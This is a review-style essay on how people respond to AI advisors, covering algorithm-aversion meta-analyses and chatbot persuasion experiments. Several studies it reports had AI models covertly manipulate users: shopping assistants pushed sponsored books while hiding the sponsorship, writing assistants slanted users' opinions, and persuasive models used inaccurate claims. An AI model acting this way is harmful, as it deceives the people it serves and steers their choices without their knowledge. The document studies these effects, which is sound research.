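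People were about as averse to AI when one condition failed as when both did. In an analysis that excludes eight outlying results, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an average effect of −0.43 where AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal, −0.47 where the task seemed impersonal but AI seemed less capable, and −0.36 where both conditions failed. Results also varied widely within each category. Even where both conditions held, the range expected to contain 80% of true effects in new studies ran from −0.14, a mild aversion, to 0.67.

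This framework has two limitations. Coders, rather than participants, judged how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, and the coders' own sense of where people like AI may have influenced their ratings. The articles also all date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers and found mild aversion to AI on average. People responded least favorably to robots and more favorably to AI assistants and plain algorithms. They also responded less favorably to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, particularly in judgments of AI's competence and performance.

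Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found mild aversion that was shrinking over time.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Preference for AI over humans (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | +0.27 if both conditions hold, −0.50 otherwise |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

These averages are small. If responses follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.21 means that about 58% of people rate the human above the average rating for AI, compared with 50% if there were no preference. The three meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also disagree on some details. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively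 to robots.

The averages are also a poor guide to how people respond to AI *advisors*, because they combine very different uses of AI. In more than half of Li and colleagues' effect sizes, the AI carried out a task with little or no human intervention. People were more accepting when it only gave advice, by 0.34 standard deviations after adjustment for other features of the studies. They were also more accepting of AI that seemed more capable than humans (by 0.48) and of general-purpose AI (by 0.28), but less accepting of AI that looked or talked like a human (by 0.38).

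A chatbot helping someone choose a laptop gives advice, is general-purpose and talks like a human, so these findings support conflicting predictions about how people would respond to its advice. Few of the studies resemble that situation. Only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved human-like AI, and only 7 came from real-world settings.

### Studies with current chatbots

In newer experiments, people discuss a question with the advisor instead of receiving a single number. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions and then discuss some of them by text with an advisor who argued for a particular answer. In one experiment, the advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and the instructions called both only "an advisor". People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the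 time and with the human 65%.

The advice differed as well as the advisor, so this is not algorithm appreciation in Logg and colleagues' sense. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and its arguments may simply have been better. The experiment does include a rough test of the label's effect. About half of the people with a human advisor wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made little difference to whether they were persuaded (51% and 47%). But participants formed the belief themselves, perhaps because of how well their advisor wrote, so this evidence is weaker than if the label had been randomly assigned.

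Another comparison suggests that the label matters less than the argument. In an experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint attributed to "the LLM Assistant" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). On the last question, students accepted the AI's answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint.

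Label effects do not always appear with simpler advice either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people received identical advice labeled as coming from a human or an AI. People revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels.

Jones and colleagues' work is more useful on how mistakes affect an AI's persuasiveness. In the comparison with human advisors, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. An AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded people 90% of the time in the fifth, while one that had been right in only two persuaded them 55% of the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people judge machines more harshly for errors, although the human advisors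 were less persuasive from the start, so their success rate had less room to fall.

A bad record had no significant effect when people could not see it. In the experiment with students, the assistant's last task was to talk them out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident about. Among students who had been finding out the right answers along the way, an assistant that had always been right succeeded 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the assistant until it proved itself, but trust generally started high and fell only after visible mistakes.

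Someone who buys a laptop on a chatbot's recommendation rarely finds out whether another laptop would have been better. The algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe may therefore give users little protection, because it develops only after they notice errors.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined advice about a decision with no right answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an advisor whether it was an AI or a person.

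People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors by 0.91 to 0.98 standard deviations, far larger differences than any in the meta-analyses. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount: they were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The experiment could hardly have detected a greater influence from the AI, because the two kinds of advisor recommended nearly the same amounts, about £37 and £36 when they suggested one. The ratings are also hard to interpret, since the AI wrote about eight times as much as the human advisors and agreed with people more often. Still, Maier and colleagues show that people can rate an AI's advice much more highly than a person's without acting on it any differently.

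### From appreciation to neutrality

Logg and colleagues' experiments give little support to the idea that algorithm appreciation comes from seeing machines as neutral. The machine heuristic would suggest that people rely more on an algorithm than on a person because they think the person has an agenda. But the human advisors in these experiments had no agenda, since the people who guessed the man's weight in an earlier study gained nothing from what later participants answered. Perceived neutrality could explain the greater reliance on the algorithm only if participants suspected these strangers of slanting their guesses.

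A simpler explanation is that participants thought the algorithm was better at the task. In the airline experiment, they were much more confident in the algorithm's estimate than in a human's. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm is, they most often described mathematics, equations or calculation. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies credited the model with avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Consistency is related to fairness, but consistent advice can still be biased, as when a salesperson recommends the most expensive laptop to every customer.

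The chatbot studies come closer to measuring perceived motives. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study rated the AI as more reliable, likeable and persuasive than the human advisors, but not as significantly less deceptive. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study found the AI more trustworthy. However, neither advisor had any obvious interest in the size of the donation, so the experiment gave participants little reason to think about motives.

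The advisor in these experiments mostly supplied information, whereas a persuader wants a particular outcome. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the advisor as a strategic actor with a target. Suppose a shopper thinks a laptop is worth $900, and the shop's pricing tool gives a value of $1,200 because the shop wants to sell it at that price. If he gives this advice a weight of 0.45, his estimate rises to $1,035. If a salesperson gives him the same figure and he gives it a weight of 0.30, his estimate rises to $990. His estimate is therefore $45 higher with the tool, provided that he is no more suspicious of the motives behind its figure than he would be of advice from a stranger with nothing to gain.

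Researchers could test this by varying the advisor's stake as well as its label. They would tell some participants that the shop profits from a high valuation, and others that the valuation comes from an independent source. If the shop's interest made people rely much less on a salesperson but hardly changed how much they relied on an algorithm, that would be good evidence that people presume algorithms are neutral. If it reduced reliance on both equally, any remaining advantage for the algorithm would probably come from its apparent competence. None of the experiments in this section varied the advisor's stake in this way.

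However, an AI advisor may not need to seem neutral to be persuasive. The students in Jones and colleagues' study had seen evidence of the assistant's competence, since it had given them four correct answers. It then persuaded two thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been very sure of. A retailer's chatbot could earn the same kind of trust by answering questions about memory and battery life accurately before it recommended the expensive model.

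## The view that a helpful role hides persuasive intent

Even people who don't think machines are objective or especially competent might not be suspicious of an AI advisor. A shopper who asks a chatbot for help may assume it is doing what he asked, and never wonder whether it is trying to sell him something. On this view, the chatbot avoids suspicion more because of its role as a helper than because it is a machine.

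### The argument in premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People resist a message when they infer persuasive intent behind it.
2. They infer that intent from cues, such as a visible sponsor, an uninvited approach or one-sided pleading.
3. An assistant that the user has asked for help shows few of these cues.
4. Therefore its influence meets less resistance than the same influence would if it came from an obvious persuader.

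A laptop advert interrupts the shopper, carries the maker's name and praises one product. A chatbot answers a question he has asked and may not mention a sponsor. Its answer can be as one-sided as the advert, but he wants it to favour one laptop because he asked which to buy, so an honest recommendation and a paid one can look the same to him.

An assistant can influence a user through which options it selects and how it presents them, without arguing for any of them. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) call this passive persuasion in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Their example is a hotel-booking assistant that marks certain hotels as "Featured".

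The argument overlaps with the helper heuristic, under which people trust an interface because it seems to be there to help. But the argument requires only that nothing about the chatbot makes the shopper suspicious, not that he feels any warmth towards it.

To show that people resist a message when they infer persuasive intent, researchers have to change the apparent intent and keep the message the same. The experiments on overheard conversations and forewarning did roughly this, although warnings had almost no effect on people with little at stake. Showing that people rely on particular cues to infer that intent requires separate evidence. Researchers have to add or remove one cue at a time and ask people what the speaker seems to want. Campbell and Kirmani did this with the timing of a salesperson's flattery, but their result doesn't show how much a sponsor's name or an uninvited approach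 matters.

Testing the premise about assistants requires evidence of what users notice while an assistant is steering them. To test the conclusion, a study would need to have a helper steer one group and an open persuader steer another in the same way. Most of the relevant research is about what users notice.

### An assistant with books to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and expected to receive it. (The researchers discovered after collecting the data that they could not deliver the books, and paid out their retail price.)

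The system randomly designated one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. Participants shopped under one of five conditions:

- Search placement: a conventional search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Chat placement: an AI shopping assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five.
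- Active persuasion: the same assistant, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to admit it.
- Persuasion with labels: an assistant that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- Subtle persuasion: an assistant with instructions to push the sponsored book without letting the user notice.

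Each assistant ran on one of five leading models of the time, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The last column comes from a separate choice between keeping the book and taking $1, which participants made once before and once after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

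| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

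Replacing the search page with a chat raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. When the assistant also argued for the sponsored book, the share was 34 points higher than with chat placement alone, so the arguments changed the choice of about one person in three.

The five models did not differ significantly within any condition once the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiments could have missed fairly large differences. Under active persuasion, the rates ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5.

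Before they learned about the sponsorship, 30% to 39% of participants in each condition kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created real conviction, because people would readily have given up a book they had accepted only under pressure. That is reasonable, but most participants in every condition preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. They can't have cared much about the choice, so they had little reason to resist the assistants.

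The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. About 38% had kept it at first, so this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as those who had not, even though they already knew about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people learned something beyond what was on the labels from the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

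### Unnoticed influence and the cost of hiding it

Most people reported no bias, but the assistant influenced some of them. Under active persuasion, 61% of participants chose a sponsored book and 22% reported bias, so at least 39% chose a sponsored book without reporting bias. Under chat placement, only 27% of all participants chose one.

People who reported bias under active persuasion identified the sponsored books with 80% accuracy, so detection was low mainly because few people suspected anything. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people must infer a persuasive motive before they can cope with it.

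The figures probably overstate how often people missed the promotion. In the condition with labels, the researchers warned everyone that the assistant would promote certain books and marked those books on the screen, yet only 40% reported bias. Many of the rest probably noticed the promotion but did not think of it as bias, perhaps because they expect shops to promote things. Some people in the other conditions may also have noticed the promotion without reporting bias.

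Hiding the intent also made the assistant less persuasive. The subtle assistant's persuasion rate was 20.5 percentage points lower than that of the one that pushed openly, which removed about 60% of the gain over chat placement. The remaining 13.8-point advantage was still significant.

The effect seems to come from what the assistant wrote. Under active persuasion, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They were also 65 percentage points more likely to connect it to the user's stated tastes, and 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to its competitors. The subtle assistant had instructions to keep the descriptions similar in length, and the differences fell to 29 words in length, 33 points in personal appeals and 38 points in caveats.

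The tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were warning people off the alternatives and describing those alternatives flatly. Heavy use of these tactics is also easy to notice. If an assistant calls four novels adequate and the fifth unforgettable, it pushes the reader strongly toward the fifth but also gives them a reason to question the recommendation. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in tactics account for 57% of the gap between active and subtle persuasion. The estimate is uncertain because the models chose their tactics during the conversation, and users who were easy to persuade may have prompted them to use more.

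The labelled assistant also persuaded more people than the subtle one, by about 15 points. In this experiment, a retailer that cared only about sales would have done better by admitting the sponsorship and selling hard than by hiding it. This result counts against the argument, which implies that an assistant is persuasive largely because people don't see its intent. It doesn't refute the argument, because the two assistants used different tactics and a label is only one form of disclosure.

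The effect of the labels is also uncertain. They reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points compared with active persuasion, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers tested active persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled and subtle assistants in a separate experiment in February, so participants were not randomly assigned across all three. Both groups were recruited in the same way, and differences between them are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for subtlety, but they could explain a gap of 5.7 points.

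### Biased search rankings

People overlooked this kind of influence before they had chatbots. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, report five experiments in the United States and India in which search results favoured one election candidate. The biased rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that nobody showed any awareness of it.

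*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports that only 8.6% of people recognised the bias in one of these experiments, which had more than 2,000 participants from all 50 US states. The argument about unnoticed influence would predict this low figure. But the people who recognised the bias, rather than resisting it, moved even further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and Li suggest that people may have too much faith in computer output. Another possibility is that people who read the results more closely were both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it.

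Epstein and Li ran three similar experiments on topics other than elections, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the topic. In one, 378 people read short summaries of the cases for and against artificial intelligence and said which they favoured. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that offered everyone the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the most critical pages first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

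In the two groups with biased rankings, the number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155. Epstein and Li report this as a 25% increase, which makes the shift seem larger than it was, because the 31 additional people were about 13% of the 246 in those groups. Their measure gave 30.9% in an experiment on fracking and 17.8% in one on whether people are born gay.

In the AI experiment, 38.2% of people in the biased groups noticed the slant, which Epstein and Li say is typical when researchers do nothing to disguise it. They asked whether anything had bothered participants and let them explain, rather than asking about bias directly, because leading questions inflate the answers. Salvi and colleagues' result is more striking because they did ask directly, and still less than a quarter of people reported bias under active persuasion.

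Alerts worked better than people's own suspicions. Researchers tested them in three later experiments on election searches with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Voting preferences shifted by 39.0% without an alert, by 22.1% with one and by 13.8% with a more detailed one. The alerts also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked results. These findings support the premise that people resist an attempt to influence them once they know about it, though the alerts did not remove the effect.

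People go to a search engine, as they do to an assistant, with a question of their own, and the search engine in these experiments showed no sign of a sponsor. However, a search engine has no friendly manner and doesn't hold a conversation. The results therefore suggest that people often miss bias in a source they have chosen to consult, but they don't show that people miss it because they believe the source is trying to help.

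*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later article in the same line of research, offers a different explanation. It says that most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is almost always at the top, so people learn to trust the highest results and continue to do so when they ask an open question, such as which guitar brand is best. This trust would be based on a record of accuracy, like the trust students developed in Jones and colleagues' assistant after it gave them several correct answers.

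A direct answer may also discourage people from checking. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, 421 people used a search engine with biased rankings, and about half also saw a box that answered their question. Those who saw the box clicked on 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for the others. The shift in votes was slightly larger with the box (48.7% against 44.1%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

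### Opinionated writing assistants

A writing assistant seems even less like a persuader than a shopping assistant does, because people use it to express their own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group and bad when it helped another.

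People who received favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. Accepting text to finish quickly does not fully explain this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the slant persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

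The assistant also shifted the opinions participants gave in a survey afterwards. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who received favourable suggestions. The effects were small (0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but participants wrote with the assistant for only a few minutes and were never told what to think.

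Few people noticed the slant. Among participants whose views the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The figure was 30% among those whose views it contradicted, though more than half of that group still agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. The question combined two judgments, so some people may have agreed because each suggestion was reasonable, without considering whether the whole set was balanced. Balance is also hard to judge one suggestion at a time. A person sees a sensible sentence about online communities, then another about keeping in touch with family, and can see that they are one-sided only by considering them together.

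Only about a third of the people whose views the assistant supported, and about a fifth of those whose views it contradicted, thought that it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, and point out that a model can favour one view by accident. In that case, there is no persuasive intent to discover, and even someone very good at reading motives could miss the influence.

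In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and several of the same researchers published two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, they asked 1,485 people to write about standardised testing in education. Biased suggestions moved opinions almost half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text. The effect was weaker among participants who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing.

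The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. About three quarters of those who used the biased assistants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

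In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

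News reports differ on what the warning said. Dolan and Naaman describe a warning about bias, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice like that would make people doubt the assistant's competence but give them no reason to suspect that it favoured one side, so it would be a poor test of whether people resist an assistant they know is trying to persuade them.

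### Whether helpfulness is the cause

If a helpful role hides persuasive intent, few people should detect it, but low detection would also occur for reasons unrelated to that role. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the sponsored book was chosen at random from five that the system had retrieved for the user's request, so it was usually a plausible suggestion. Each person had only one conversation and could not see how the assistant would have described the same book without a sponsor. People might have missed a human bookseller's motive in these circumstances too, much as busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments tended to miss a salesperson's.

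Salvi and colleagues also never varied how helpful the AI seemed. All four chat conditions used an "AI shopping assistant", so comparing them shows the effects of persuasion, labels and subtlety, but not of the role. The closest test is the comparison between the search page and chat placement, where the assistant put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. People rated their experience with the assistant higher (4.16 out of 5, against 3.85 for the search page), but they were not significantly more likely to choose the sponsored book and no less likely to report bias. This gives no sign that the role made people less wary, although they had little reason to be wary of neutral descriptions.

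The writing experiments have the same gap, since every assistant in them was there to help. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. She suggested that people might adjust their opinions to match what they had written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. Any of these could happen whether or not the assistant seemed helpful, and could continue after a warning.

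An algorithm can also influence people without acting as a helpful assistant or making an argument. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The algorithm didn't converse with them or give reasons, and people knew only that it had been trained for the task.

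A better test would keep the assistant's words the same and change its role. Researchers could tell half of the participants that they were talking to a shopping assistant and the other half that it was a sales agent for the publisher. If the argument is right, people would see more persuasive intent in the sales agent and choose fewer of its books. They might instead see the intent and choose the books anyway, as many people did when the books carried labels. In that case, the assistant's helpful role would explain why people fail to notice its influence, but not why the influence works.

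## The views that the source hardly matters or that AI is already distrusted

If an assistant's helpful role only keeps people from noticing its influence, something else must make the influence work, and the obvious candidate is what the assistant writes. People may respond to arguments and pay little attention to who makes them, in which case an AI advisor can persuade without seeming neutral or helpful. Other researchers think the source matters a good deal, but to AI's disadvantage, because people already distrust machines that try to influence them. If either view is correct, the machine heuristic would explain little.

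### The same message under different labels

A simple way to test whether the source matters is to keep a message the same and change its stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people have firm views on the four policies used, which included letting colleges pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. One group read that the author was an expert AI model, another read that it was a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author.

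The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The increase was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, and among those who saw the human label, 89.3% did.

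The confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from a 2.89-point disadvantage for AI to a 0.80-point advantage, which rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one. The AI label could have reduced the message's average effect by almost a third. Among people who believed the label they saw, the estimated disadvantage was 1.82 points, which was close to significance (p = .063).

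*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on beliefs people already held. The researchers asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief using facts and evidence. Half the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

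Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues had seen good reasons to expect the AI label to be more persuasive, since a chatbot is neither a Democrat nor a Republican and people might be less embarrassed to change their minds in front of one. If perceived neutrality makes AI persuasive, the AI label should have increased the effect here.

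The "expert" label was ambiguous, however. Of the people who saw it, 45% clearly described their partner as human in their comments afterwards, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result, although people who suspect an AI may be easier or harder to persuade than others.

Other label experiments have had similar results. Jung and colleagues found that an AI label had no significant effect on ratings of a tweet. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot moved opinions by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 without one.

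### Why AI arguments persuade

If the label does so little, the content of the messages must explain most of their effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present plenty of facts and evidence.

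Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. This moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when instructed to use information than under other instructions, even though fewer of its claims were accurate (62% compared with 78%).

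Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, applied this explanation to the gap in persuasiveness between AI and people. Their human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

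The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' speed and message length. These systems wrote about 55 words in a minute and a half, instead of almost 300 words in under a second. The unlimited AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the limited one tied with them. The limit also reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

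Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no significant difference. This is the best evidence that the arguments themselves persuade people, because it explains AI's advantage without reference to what people think of machines.

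The limit reduced the number of claims the AI made, but people also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. If people defer to machines, the AI could have lost some of its influence by seeming less like one. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the loss, since the number of claims also predicted which humans were persuasive, and seeming to be an AI gave no benefit in the label experiments.

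A larger problem is that "the arguments persuade" could mean either that people follow the reasoning and find it sound, or that they are impressed by how much their partner has to say. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations in the debater experiments, and they mention that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. People were poor at judging individual claims, since the share of their partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether they felt the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

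People cannot check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, so they have to take most of them on trust. A shopper who reads that one laptop's battery lasts three hours longer than another's is persuaded only if he believes it, and he may believe it because he thinks the source is competent and has no reason to lie. The arguments may therefore depend on the source's credibility. This is an inference, since the experiments did not measure why people accepted the claims.

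Information may also matter only for changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models encourage people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for producing signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies). Across conditions, the effects on attitudes and on signing were not significantly correlated.

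Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause, so many of them probably needed encouragement more than an argument. Explaining what an action would achieve may be a better way to encourage them. In the last experiment comparing AI with expert humans, an AI instructed to explain what donations accomplish raised about 15 pence more out of a £1 bonus for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

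### What the labels leave out

The label experiments show that it makes little difference whether people think an AI or a human expert wrote a message. They do not show that the source's motives make little difference, because the labels identify the author without revealing a motive. "AI" does not indicate who deployed the system or why. "Policy expert" suggests someone who knows about the policy but is not necessarily an advocate for it, and "expert" is even vaguer.

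Suppose a shopper finds a favourable laptop review equally convincing whether he is told that it was written by an AI or by an engineer at a consumer magazine. He may think that neither author has anything to gain. His answer does not show how he would have reacted if the author had been the manufacturer's sales director. If he would have dismissed the review in that case, its apparent neutrality helped convince him, even though switching between two seemingly neutral authors made no difference.

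Perceived neutrality could still matter a great deal despite these null results, if people saw the AI and the expert as about equally neutral. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that AI has an advantage over *every* kind of human source. An AI could still have an advantage over a salesperson or a campaigner, which neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Boissin and colleagues tested.

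There is some direct evidence that people respond differently to a chatbot when they have a reason to think it is biased than when they know only that it is a chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people discussed a misconception with a language model. The stronger of two treatments concerning the model's political bias lowered people's ratings of how persuasive it had been by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20) and their general trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10).

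This makes it hard to argue that the source is irrelevant. But it does not show that people start out thinking AI is especially neutral, since a warning of bias could also reduce trust in a source that people trusted only moderately.

### Conversations in which the human label did better

Other experiments have found that the label can matter, but in the opposite direction to what the machine heuristic predicts. In Goel's (2025) *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, people with a false or unsupported political belief discussed it with ChatGPT, thinking they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to a more accurate belief. People changed their beliefs more if they thought their partner was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT.

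The difference was larger in an experiment by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a related conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to support this deception. A control group talked to the model about the fire service.

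Ballot and colleagues found that, compared with the control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label. They had predicted that the AI label would work better, partly because of the machine heuristic. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by 0.52 standard deviations, and as more of a threat to their freedom. In a statistical model, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the gap between the labels.

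These results suggest that perceived neutrality matters, but that participants saw the AI as less neutral. They are probably the most serious challenge to the idea that people assume machines are impartial, because the researchers directly measured both perceived neutrality and belief change in a real conversation.

Participants rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, so some may have rated it higher because they had come to agree with their partner. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting. If these 87 had stayed in and changed their minds only as much as the AI group, the average fall with the human label would have been about 11 points instead of 13, still well above the AI group's 7. Removing them could explain most of the gap only if the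 debates had hardly affected them.

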